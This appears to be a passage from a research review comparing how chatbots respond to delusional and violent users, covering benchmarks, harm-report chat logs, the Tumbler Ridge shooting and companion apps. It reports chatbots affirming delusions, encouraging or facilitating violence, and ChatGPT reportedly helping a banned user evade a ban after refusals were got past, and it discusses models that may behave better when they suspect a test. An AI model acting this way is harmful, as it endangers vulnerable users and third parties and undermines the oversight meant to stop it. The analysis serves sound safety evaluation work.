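Claude's 2 percent corresponds to one success in 60 attempts, and the model tested was Haiku, Anthropic's small model. Meta AI did almost as well, but that was because an automatic filter blocked the conversation before the model could respond. In "Killer Apps," Meta AI had assisted in 97 percent of responses. The two tests cover different harms and use different conversations, so the figures do not measure an improvement, but they show how a product can become much safer without any change in the model's willingness to agree with people.

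ChatGPT did better in its app than through its API, but Steel and colleagues could not tell whether the app's lower rate came from its added protections or from the different models used. They had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app mostly used GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5.

### Why differences between developers cannot isolate the training

Anthropic's Claude usually does best in these tests. Anthropic has measured sycophancy since 2022, but Claude's results could instead be due to its training to refuse dangerous requests or to follow a constitution that covers ethics in general. Developers do not publish a common measure of how much anti-sycophancy training their models have had, so researchers cannot rank the models by it.

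A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose a chatbot's rate of assistance falls by b percentage points for each unit of anti-sycophancy training and by c points for each unit of refusal training. The difference between two developers is then:

difference in assistance = b × (difference in anti-sycophancy training) + c × (difference in refusal training)

Suppose, using invented values, that one unit of anti-sycophancy training makes a chatbot assist simulated attackers 2 percentage points less often (b = 2), and one unit of the other kind of training makes it assist 20 points less often (c = 20). If a cautious developer does one more unit of each than its rival, its chatbot will assist 22 points less often. Someone who knew only about the anti-sycophancy training would credit it with all 22 points, although it contributed only 2. Testing more companies' chatbots would not remove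 this error if cautious developers tend to do more of both kinds of training.

To compare developers' models, researchers would have to measure and adjust for refusal training, filters, system prompts, the model's version, its ability to follow a long conversation and the product's purpose. Perplexity, for example, is mainly a search service, and it may help a simulated attacker by retrieving web pages, without having been trained to please anyone. Only a handful of companies build the leading models, so there are more possible causes than developers to compare, and statistical adjustment cannot separate the causes.

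In "Killer Apps", Snapchat's My AI refused most requests and ChatGPT assisted with most, although Gizmodo notes that My AI runs on ChatGPT's technology. The two products may have used different versions of OpenAI's models, or Snapchat may have added stricter instructions or filters for its young users. Neither explanation has much to do with how OpenAI trained its models to avoid sycophancy.

Comparing two versions from the same developer removes some of these differences. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of delusional conversations, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat app. The study also found large differences between API and app results, so even a comparison within one company can depend on where the researchers run it.

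A developer could avoid most of these problems by training two copies of one model that differ only in their anti-sycophancy data, then testing both with the same filters and instructions. The test would need far more conversations than "Killer Apps" had. A chatbot that never explicitly encouraged violence in 72 independent responses could still do so in as many as 4 percent of similar cases. The developer would need about 1,100 responses from each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 4 percent to 2 percent. Automated conversations like those in Elevate make a test of that size affordable. The simulated users would have to ask for the model's approval as well as its help.

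## How different developers' models respond to delusional beliefs, and whether the rankings agree

A chatbot can support a violent plan without approving of it or helping with it. Suppose the employee's colleague never took credit for anything, and the employee instead wrongly believes that the colleague is plotting to kill him. A chatbot that agrees he is in danger strengthens his motive for violence, because someone who thinks his life is at risk may see an attack as self-defense.

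A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it, and the employee's belief is persecutory. Most people with such beliefs never attack anyone. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto et al., 2026) explains why confirming a delusion can still be dangerous. It draws on the psychologist Brendan Maher's argument that people with delusions often reason normally from an abnormal premise. Once a model affirms the premise, the actions that follow from it seem rational, and the model's advice against them loses its force.

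After anti-sycophancy training, the small model that O'Brien and colleagues studied took the user's side less often in quarrels but became slightly more accepting of delusional statements. Such training should have a better chance of working on delusions than on true grievances, because a delusion involves a false claim that the model can correct. *Syco-bench*, a public benchmark, also tests siding with the user and accepting delusions separately.

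### Delusions and harmful requests in scripted conversations

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations. Over 12 messages in each script, the user starts out lonely or curious, develops a delusion, and moves toward a harmful act. The delusions concern a romance with the chatbot, a grand mission, or hidden messages in ordinary events. Half of the scripts state the belief and the harmful intent openly, and the rest only hint at them.

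GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 0 to 2 on two measures, confirming the delusion and enabling harm. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest averages, 0.26 for delusions and 0.03 for harm, followed by GPT-5 with 0.42 and 0.41. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, 1.34 and 1.18. Sorting the models by either score gives almost the same order. The exception is DeepSeek V3.1, which confirmed delusions about as much as the Gemini models but enabled less harm.

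The scores for confirming delusions and for going along with harmful requests had a rank correlation of 0.77, so a model that did one usually did the other. This fits a common cause. However, the same judge gave both scores after reading the same conversation, and some scripts were harder than others for most models. These factors would produce a correlation even if the two behaviors had separate causes.

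The scripts that Au Yeung and colleagues label as harm to others involve a user who wants to found a commune with features of a cult, and the harm was rarely violent. In one conversation, the model warned against manipulative tactics but described them, then drafted an agreement for members to pool their assets. Models suggested outside help less often in these scripts than in those about suicide.

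Models did worse when users only hinted at a delusion than when they stated it openly. The average score for confirming the delusion rose from 0.76 to 1.07, and the score for enabling harm rose from 0.56 to 0.82. A user who fears a colleague might similarly ask how to tell whether someone is following him, and never mention violence.

### Accepting a delusion without flattering the user

Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, used a much longer conversation. A researcher played "Lee," a depressed and isolated man who gradually comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn exchange with GPT-5 in September 2025. By the end, GPT-5 had taken the name Anima, claimed it was becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

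The researchers then gave five models one of 16 test messages, preceded by none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it. Each model treated Anima's replies as its own. People with training in psychology rated 195 new replies without knowing which model had written them. The risk score, from 0 to 3, is the average of four ratings: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it and making misleading claims about AI.

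Grok 4.1 Fast had an average risk score of 1.91, Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and GPT-4o 1.51. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.26 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.12. Each of the first three models scored significantly higher than each of the last two, but the differences among the first three and between the last two were not statistically significant.

The raters scored praise separately and found that praise and risk did not consistently occur together. GPT-4o averaged 2.13 out of 3 for accepting delusions but only 1.00 for praise. Praise sometimes appeared in safe replies and was missing from several of the most damaging ones. Removing flattery from a model could therefore leave its acceptance of delusions in place. This is evidence that flattery and acceptance are separate. It is not evidence that sycophancy in the wider sense is unrelated to delusions, because accepting a user's false belief is itself factual sycophancy.

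Gemini 3 Pro often accepted a delusion while opposing what the user wanted to do about it. When Lee concluded that nobody else was really conscious, Gemini replied that other people were real but that the system was not currently rendering them "at full consciousness resolution." Nicholls and colleagues call this "harm reduction within the frame." It protects other people only weakly, because a user who rejects the model's account of the simulation's rules also loses the reason it gave for treating others well. Claude Opus 4.5 occasionally did the same, telling Lee that his awakening was real while urging him not to recruit followers.

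In one test message, which resembled a persecutory delusion, Lee wrote that his reflection was a separate being preparing to take his place. Even without the earlier conversation, GPT-4o accepted that the being existed and suggested a paranormal investigator, and Grok recommended a ritual. When given the earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 and Claude treated the experience as a possible symptom and urged Lee to seek help. A response that treats the threat as real might contain only harmless advice, but it still confirms the user's belief that something is threatening him.

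GPT-5, which helped write Lee's history, encouraged a delusion over more than 100 turns even though it is less sycophantic than GPT-4o. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released three months later, resisted the same material. OpenAI released an update on psychosis and mania in October, between the two models. The timing suggests that this direct training mattered, although OpenAI changed other things as well.

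According to Nicholls and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, also included a separate measure of how often the model encouraged delusions and reported marked improvement over the previous generation. Anthropic defined this behavior as an extreme form of sycophancy, so progress on delusions counts as progress on sycophancy even if the model praises users or endorses revenge as often as before.

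### Simulated users with different conditions

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested a wider range of simulated users. In their method, SIM-VAIL, one language model plays a person with a psychological vulnerability and tries to provoke an unsafe reply. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, mania and psychosis, and one of six aims, such as having a belief validated or getting permission for something risky. They tested nine chatbots on all 30 combinations three times each, for a total of 810 conversations of up to 10 turns. A judge model rated how concerning the chatbot's behavior was on a scale from 1 to 10.

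The models' behavior was most concerning with users who had psychosis or mania, and it worsened faster during those conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average rating (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except at xAI, which makes Grok.

The models gave less concerning replies to psychologically healthy users with the same six aims. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that much of the danger comes from replies that would support most people but feed a particular user's condition. For example, sympathy for someone who feels watched may confirm to them that there is something to fear. A sycophancy test with ordinary users could miss this problem.

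### Sycophancy, delusions and violence in the same models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured all three behaviors in the same models. The researchers collected 589 excerpts from real conversations involving 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, and GPT-5.1 judged whether that reply showed a given behavior. The researchers mostly chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had shown that behavior, so the rates describe difficult cases.

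The table shows the percentage of replies with each behavior. The sycophancy column is the simple average of the benchmark's five measures, which include affirming the user and attributing grand significance to the user's ideas.

| Model | Sycophancy | Endorses delusion | Facilitates violence | Discourages violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 36.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
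| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 51.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 59.8 | 13.2 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 32.1 | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36 | 62.3 | 14.9 | 20.6 |

Models in the benchmark ranked similarly on endorsing delusions and facilitating violence. The same three models had the highest rates of both, and the GPT-5.4 models had the lowest. Sycophancy was less closely related to either. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 were about equally sycophantic, but GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions 15 times as often. GPT-5.4 still affirmed the user in 62 percent of replies on the benchmark's most common measure of sycophancy, so it had almost stopped endorsing delusions while keeping much of its warmth.

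Discouraging violence seems to be a separate skill from avoiding sycophancy or refusing to facilitate violence. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had the lowest sycophancy score but also discouraged violence least often. Grok 4.20 facilitated violence more than any other model, yet it discouraged violence at least as often as the Claude models did. The columns for facilitating and discouraging violence come from different sets of conversations, so a reply not counted in one should not be assumed to count in the other. No model should be expected to score 100 percent for discouraging violence, since users do not express violent intent in every message.

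Comparisons between versions from the same developer give some support to the first view, that these behaviors improve together. Sycophancy, endorsement of delusions and facilitation of violence all fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did in the chat app. But other changes between versions, such as OpenAI's direct mental health training, could explain these improvements. Large improvements on delusions and violence can also occur without a lower overall sycophancy score, as they did between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4.

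Claude Opus 4.7 was trained on relationship scenarios, so comparing it with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, could have shown whether that training also changed how the model responds to delusions or violence. Moore and colleagues did not include Opus 4.6, so their results don't allow that comparison.

The figures on violence are fragile because they come from only four people's conversations, and the gap between Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in facilitating violence is about four replies out of 280. Even the fall in facilitation from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is uncertain. Moore and colleagues estimate it at 6 percentage points for violence and self-harm together, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 15. The rise in discouraging harm is much clearer, at 41 points with an interval from 25 to 54.

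### Where the rankings agree

GPT-5 ranked first on an earlier benchmark, Spiral-Bench. Its creator, AI researcher Sam Paech, had the language model Kimi-K2 play a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 points for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

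The five comparisons used different users and scorers:

| Comparison | User's messages | Scorer | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench, from The Decoder | Kimi-K2 | Language model | GPT-5, o3 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | Written script | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Researcher's roleplay | People | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Instant | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o |
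| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Real conversations | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 models | Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models generally do well, and Grok does badly wherever it appears in the table. Gemini models tend to confirm delusions at high rates. The methods differ so much that one faulty judge is unlikely to explain this agreement. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic ranks first is much less certain, and changes with the model version, the simulated user and perhaps the judge.

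The models also rank differently on delusions than on sycophancy and violent requests. The next table combines the earlier *ELEPHANT* and "Killer Apps" results with the risk scores from Nicholls and colleagues. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Developer's models | Siding with both parties to a quarrel | Risk with delusions, December 2025 | Assisting simulated attackers, November–December 2025 |
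|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15% (Sonnet 3.7) | 0.26 (Opus 4.5) | 32% at most (consumer chatbot) |
| GPT | 22% (GPT-5) | 0.12 (GPT-5.2 Instant) | More than half (ChatGPT) |
| Gemini | 15% (1.5 Flash) | 1.60 (3 Pro) | More than half (consumer chatbot) |

Only Claude does well in all three columns. Gemini did well on the test of whether models side with both parties, but not on delusions or FAR.AI's persuasion requests. GPT-5.2 resisted delusions best, although ChatGPT helped most of the simulated attackers in a test from around the same time.

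These results can't be used to estimate a correlation. The model versions differ across each row, sometimes by more than a year, and the last column covers whole products, including their filters and instructions. With only three developers, two unrelated rankings without ties would match perfectly by chance one time in six. The table does show that a good result on one behavior doesn't reliably predict good results on the others.

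### How far to trust the judges

Judge models might favor models from their own developer. Claude did best when Claude models acted as user and judge, and GPT-5.4 did best when GPT-5.1 was the judge. But Claude also came first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and human raters put Claude and GPT together at the top.

Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for same-developer bias by retesting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. Claude's rating worsened from 1.02 to 1.9 but remained better than the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received in the original test. They conclude that this bias does not explain Claude's lead, which goes a little too far because they compare a Claude score from one judge with a GPT-5 score from another. A complete check would have both judges rate every chatbot in both sets of conversations.

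Agreement with clinicians is a better test of a judge. In SIM-VAIL, the judge's ratings of single turns correlated with those of individual clinicians at 0.49, while clinicians' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.41. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one more clinician, which is reassuring for averages over hundreds of conversations but not for judging a single reply. In *DelusionEval*, the judging method agreed with the human majority 77.9 percent of the time. That many errors could easily distort figures for rare behaviors such as facilitating violence.

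*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement. Its judge, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 percent of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4 percent. This comparison favors the judge, because a consensus removes some of the individual errors that make clinicians disagree. On the severity of suicide risk, the judge matched the consensus only 77.5 percent of the time.

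*K-Bench* covers newer models than the other comparisons, in 125 configurations, each tested with 200 simulated patients. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score and Claude Fable 5 the best score for handling risk. The configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 on basic clinical judgment but 79.9 on asking about the risk. Threat assessors also depend on such questions. However, Vowels and colleagues treat domestic violence as a danger to the user, alongside suicide, self-harm and substance misuse, so their results don't show how a model would respond to someone planning to hurt a partner.

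### Simulated users and models that suspect a test

The choice of simulated user can change which model looks safest. These users can range from a trusting seeker who explores wild ideas with the chatbot to an angry man who wants it to confirm that a colleague is after him. In *AI Induced Psychosis*, Hua (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with Hua's own simulated users, and concluded that Claude was susceptible specifically to the Spiral-Bench character.

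Clinicians can check whether a simulated user is realistic. In SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians rated only 1 percent of the exchanges as clearly artificial. For *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), two coauthors with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated simulated messages for distress and delusional content. They saw each message without the rest of the conversation, so their ratings can't show whether the user's behavior was believable throughout.

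These tests are limited more by which delusions they cover than by the quality of the acting. Researchers have mostly studied beliefs made prominent by reports of "AI psychosis", such as that the chatbot is conscious, that the user has a spiritual mission or that the world is a simulation. Persecution is not one of the three themes in psychosis-bench. SIM-VAIL comes closer because its users with psychosis have a heightened sense of threat, but its published averages for psychosis also cover other symptoms. The tests could therefore miss a model that has learned to deny being conscious but still agrees that the neighbors are spying on the user.

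Conversation length also matters. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude became safer once they had the first 50 turns of Lee's history. But Moore and colleagues found that as more earlier messages were added, GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often and showed more delusional behavior. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of replies, compared with 30.0 percent without them. A short history may help a model recognize a problem, while a very long one may make it less likely to push back. This is only one possible explanation, because the studies used different models and conversations. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models through a simulated 30 days and identified four patterns of change, which also suggests that a ranking can depend on when the researchers stop.

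Models that recognize a test may behave better than they would with a real user. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognized the audit, but a model could notice without mentioning it. *DelusionEval* uses real conversations, but it replaces names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in casual chat and could reveal the test.

Doubt about whether a user is real can also make a model behave worse. In some of its most harmful replies to Lee, Grok wrote in its reasoning that he seemed to be roleplaying, but it never asked him whether he was. A large Qwen model in *DelusionEval* often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. A person with a delusion may sound like a character in a thriller, so models could be most likely to make this mistake with the users it would harm most.

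A ranking can go out of date without announcement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same OpenAI model through the same API two months apart and found that its behavior had reversed.

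## What real conversation logs and attacks show

Logs of real conversations avoid some problems with simulated users, because the distress is genuine and there is no test for the model to recognize. In the largest published study of such logs, chatbots encouraged violence more often than the short tests would suggest. But most of those conversations were with GPT-4o, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of later training. Few outsiders have read the conversations in the best-known later case, a school shooting in Canada.

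### Conversations from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, which the researchers advertised publicly, on a private social media site and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions.

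The remaining logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One person's history makes up 31 percent of the messages. The median conversation has 14 messages, and the longest has 5,067.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing violent thoughts or discouraging violence. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored from 0 to 10 how well each message fit a code, using the three previous messages as context. The cutoff was 7 for most codes and 9 for those about harm. Two researchers then read every user message that Gemini had labeled as violent or suicidal. They confirmed 82 of the 133 violent labels and 69 of the 81 suicidal ones.

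More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, though that category includes reassurance and restating what the user said, which aren't necessarily sycophantic. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. All 19 people received a great deal of affirmation, so the study has no comparison group with a less agreeable chatbot and can't show whether such a chatbot would have encouraged violence less.

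The logs are also relevant to the view that the goal of retaining users works against any fix. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Claims of grand significance also predicted longer conversations. However, people already absorbed in a conversation may prompt such messages, so the chatbot's flattery may not be what kept them talking.

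### How the chatbots responded to violent thoughts

For each violent or suicidal message, Moore and colleagues checked whether the chatbot showed certain behaviors within the next three messages. The table gives their published rates and, in parentheses, the number of messages that best fits each rate.

| Chatbot's response | After violent thoughts (82 messages) | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) |
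|---|---|---|
| Validated the feelings | 59.6% (50) | 66.2% (47) |
| Discouraged the harm | 16.7% (14) | 56.4% (40) |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 33.3% (28) | 9.9% (7) |

Some messages count in more than one row, because a chatbot could validate the user's anger and encourage violence in the same reply, or discourage violence in one reply and encourage it in the next.

The published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of messages. For example, 33.3 percent of 82 is 27.3. The reason is that the researchers estimated each rate with a formula that slightly adjusts the raw count:

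estimated rate = (s + 2p) ÷ (n + 2)

Here n is the number of user messages, s is how many of them the behavior followed, and p is how often the behavior would appear in any three messages. The adjustment is like adding two ordinary messages to the data, which keeps rates based on few cases from being too extreme. For these behaviors p is close to zero, so 28 out of 82 (34.1 percent) becomes about 28 ÷ 84, or 33.3 percent.

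The paper also gives two different figures for how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence. The results section puts it at 17 percent of cases, but the introduction and the chart of the results both put it at a third. The 17 percent is almost certainly the rate for discouraging violence, written in the wrong place, so one-third is the figure to use.

The code for encouragement covers both suggesting violence and giving guidance on it, so it doesn't separate moral endorsement from practical assistance. Most of the published examples are endorsement. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot accepted his delusion and approved of the violence, suggesting only that he try to resurrect her first. It described the revenge he could then take with her as "retribution incarnate." Another example, from the instructions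 for coders, includes the sentence "You should want blood."

The one-third rate is much less certain than it looks because the researchers checked every violent user message by hand, but not every chatbot reply. In a sample of ten replies that Gemini had labeled as facilitating violence, most human raters agreed with the label for only three. If the same proportion held for the 28 replies behind the one-third rate, about eight would be real encouragement, or 10 percent of the 82 cases. The labels may be more accurate right after an explicit threat, when the meaning is clearer, so the true rate could be anywhere between 10 percent and one-third.

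The violent messages also came from few people. Only two of the 19 participants sent five or more, so one unusual relationship with a chatbot could account for much of the result.

The difference between responses to violent and suicidal messages is more convincing. Human raters confirmed seven of ten sampled labels for discouraging self-harm, but only three of ten for discouraging violence. Correcting for these errors would lower the rates of discouragement to roughly 41 percent for suicidal messages and 5 percent for violent ones, still a gap of about 36 percentage points. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT since early 2023 to direct suicidal users toward help, but did not describe similar training for users who might harm others until May 2026. We would expect such a gap if each behavior needs its own training, but it could also arise because the messages came from different situations and perhaps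 from different people.

Even the lower estimate of 10 percent is well above the rate of explicit encouragement in "Killer Apps," which was about 1 percent across ten chatbots. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined encouragement differently. The simulated teenagers in "Killer Apps" also mostly ended by asking for information, while the people in the logs had often spent months confiding in a chatbot that expressed the same beliefs they did. A short test made up mostly of factual questions may miss approval that appears only in a long, emotional relationship.

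### Which conversations came before the fixes

Of the messages for which the model was recorded, 81 percent came from conversations with GPT-4o and 11.8 percent from those with GPT-5. One log spans 1,006 days, so it must have begun by spring 2023, about two years before OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A conversation's date alone doesn't show which fixes applied to it. Paying users could keep GPT-4o until February 2026, so some could have been talking to the older, more validating model months after GPT-5 replaced it. For these users, the main fix was the April 2025 rollback.

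The GPT-5 messages are more informative about later training because that model was less validating from the start. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content, but they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. They also didn't separate the replies to violent messages by model or date. The study therefore provides a baseline mostly for an older model, and its one-third rate isn't evidence that anti-sycophancy training failed.

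The Florida State University shooting also belongs to the earlier period, since it took place on April 17, 2025, a week before OpenAI began rolling out the flattering update. Mother Jones obtained the 20-year-old gunman's ChatGPT logs and reported that he had been lonely and suicidal in the preceding months. In an even earlier case, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

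### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. The shooter had used two ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's automated system flagged the first in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. According to Mother Jones, staff debated whether to call the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account instead. OpenAI discovered the second account only after police had named the shooter, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

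The contents of the accounts became public on September 24, 2026, when Mother Jones published an investigation by its national affairs editor, Mark Follman. Follman told Vennavally-Rao (*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026) that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. The Mother Jones article does not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026).

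Follman (2026), in an account run by the Canadian magazine The Tyee, reported that ChatGPT gave the Tumbler Ridge shooter tactical advice about mass killing in conversations that continued until the day of the attack. The chatbot sometimes objected or refused, but the shooter got past the refusals. When the shooter mentioned that their first account had been banned, ChatGPT reportedly offered help with avoiding another ban and added, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." In November, Joveski (2026), of the news site My Prince George Now, summarized another media report alleging that ChatGPT had taken part in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

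If the quotation is accurate, it is an example of encouragement after the first anti-sycophancy fix. The second account came after the June 2025 ban, so the exchange took place at least a month after the April rollback. It may not show a failure of GPT-5's training, because the shooter could have been using GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not retire until three days after the attack. The attack also came before OpenAI announced its training on harm to others, so the case can't show how well direct training on violence works.

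In the remark, ChatGPT approved of the shooter's interest in violent material and encouraged more of it, but it didn't claim that killing anyone would be right, so the remark isn't quite moral endorsement either. In the other passages quoted by The Canadian Press and Vennavally-Rao, ChatGPT's main failure is giving practical help, and no grievance comes up for it to judge. A Mother Jones reporter who tested ChatGPT in April 2026 got a similar mixture of tactical help and cheerful praise.

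Follman also described images of self-harm that the shooter had uploaded. Like the Florida gunman, the shooter seems to have been a danger to themselves as well as to others. In August 2025, OpenAI was still handling these two risks separately. Both can arise in the same conversation, so a model that detects only one may handle the other badly.

OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and did not respond to The Canadian Press. It had previously said that it had strengthened its safeguards, had become better at detecting banned users who return, and would now refer the first account to the police. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026).

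Outsiders may eventually be able to check Follman's account. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which is still investigating, says every company it has asked for information has complied. OpenAI has also lost an attempt to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Until the full conversations are available, the quoted passages, if genuine, can show that certain replies occurred but not how typical they were of the two accounts.

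### What the lawsuits allege

The New York Times (2026) reports that families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and that survivors filed 30 more in September. The government of British Columbia is also suing. None of the claims described here is an established fact.

One claim is that OpenAI should have told the police about the first account when it shut the account down. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the September lawsuits also accuse the company's global affairs team of overruling recommendations to do so, which OpenAI denies. This claim is about how people at the company handled a warning, so a court could accept it in full without ruling on how agreeable the chatbot was.

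The other claim is more closely related to sycophancy. According to The Guardian (2026), the September lawsuits allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to carry out the attack. To support that, the plaintiffs would need evidence of what the chatbot wrote and how it affected the shooter. A court might also treat practical help as enough, so a ruling against OpenAI would not necessarily show that the model had morally endorsed the violence.

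### What the cases cannot show

Neither the logs nor the attacks show how often chatbots encourage violence. Moore and colleagues selected people who had reported harm and whose logs contained delusions. Reporters look for chatbot conversations after an attack, but have no reason to look for them when an angry user calms down. Mother Jones lists several attacks since 2025 by people who allegedly used ChatGPT to fixate on grievances and plan violence, including one in Las Vegas and one at a school in Finland. The list shows that the problem is not limited to one case, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people voiced violent thoughts to a chatbot and did not act on them.

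The logs may also leave out some of the chatbot's better replies. When a ChatGPT user asks for a new reply or edits an earlier message, the conversation splits into branches. Moore and colleagues analyzed one branch of each conversation, usually the one the user ended on. If someone rejected a reply that discouraged violence and regenerated it until the chatbot was more sympathetic, the analysis would probably include only the sympathetic version. The sympathetic reply would still be a failure, but the measured rate would overstate how consistently encouraging the model was.

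It is even harder to tell whether a reply changed what anyone did. Suppose a chatbot encourages a third of users who voice violent thoughts, and the encouragement has no effect. A third of the users who later commit violence would still have encouragement in their logs, and each of those logs would look like evidence that the chatbot was to blame. If encouragement instead doubled the risk of violence, the share would be:

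(1/3 × 2) ÷ (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1) = 1/2

Researchers would therefore have to distinguish a rate of one-half from a rate of one-third. Even if they knew the background rate exactly, they would need complete logs from about 65 attackers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and they have only partial logs from a handful.

Individual histories don't settle the matter either. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was describing violent scenarios by June 2025, and according to Mother Jones, the police already knew about other worrying behavior. Someone with that history might have attacked without a chatbot, or months of encouragement and advice may have turned a fantasy into a plan. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make some influence plausible, since a single conversation with an approving chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel, but that behavior is far less serious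 than a mass shooting.

It would be unethical to assign people with violent plans to a chatbot that encourages them, so researchers could learn more from records AI companies already hold. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies give independent researchers anonymized data on harmful incidents, along with borderline conversations that led to no reported harm. If those records included the model version, researchers could compare how often chatbots endorsed violence when users expressed similar thoughts before and after each change in training.

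## Companion and roleplay chatbots

Most of what developers have published about reducing sycophancy concerns general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but Jaswant Singh Chail confided his plan to a companion chatbot, a product built for friendship, romance or roleplay. Companion apps such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI may run on different models, and they offer a kind of loyalty that is hard to reconcile with objecting when a user wants revenge. Improvements at OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore reach these products late, in a weaker form, or not at all.

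In a 2026 comparison of companion chatbots and assistants, the companions did more on average to confirm extreme beliefs. But some assistants did worse than some companions, so whether a product is a companion or an assistant matters less than how the company builds it.

### How a companion product can undo a model's training

A company offering a companion chatbot can train its own model, rent one from a larger developer, or download a model with public weights and fine-tune it. A rented model can improve when the developer releases a new version, provided the company switches to it. A downloaded model stays the same unless the company trains it further. Fine-tuning it on affectionate conversations could make it more sycophantic, as training for warmth did in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

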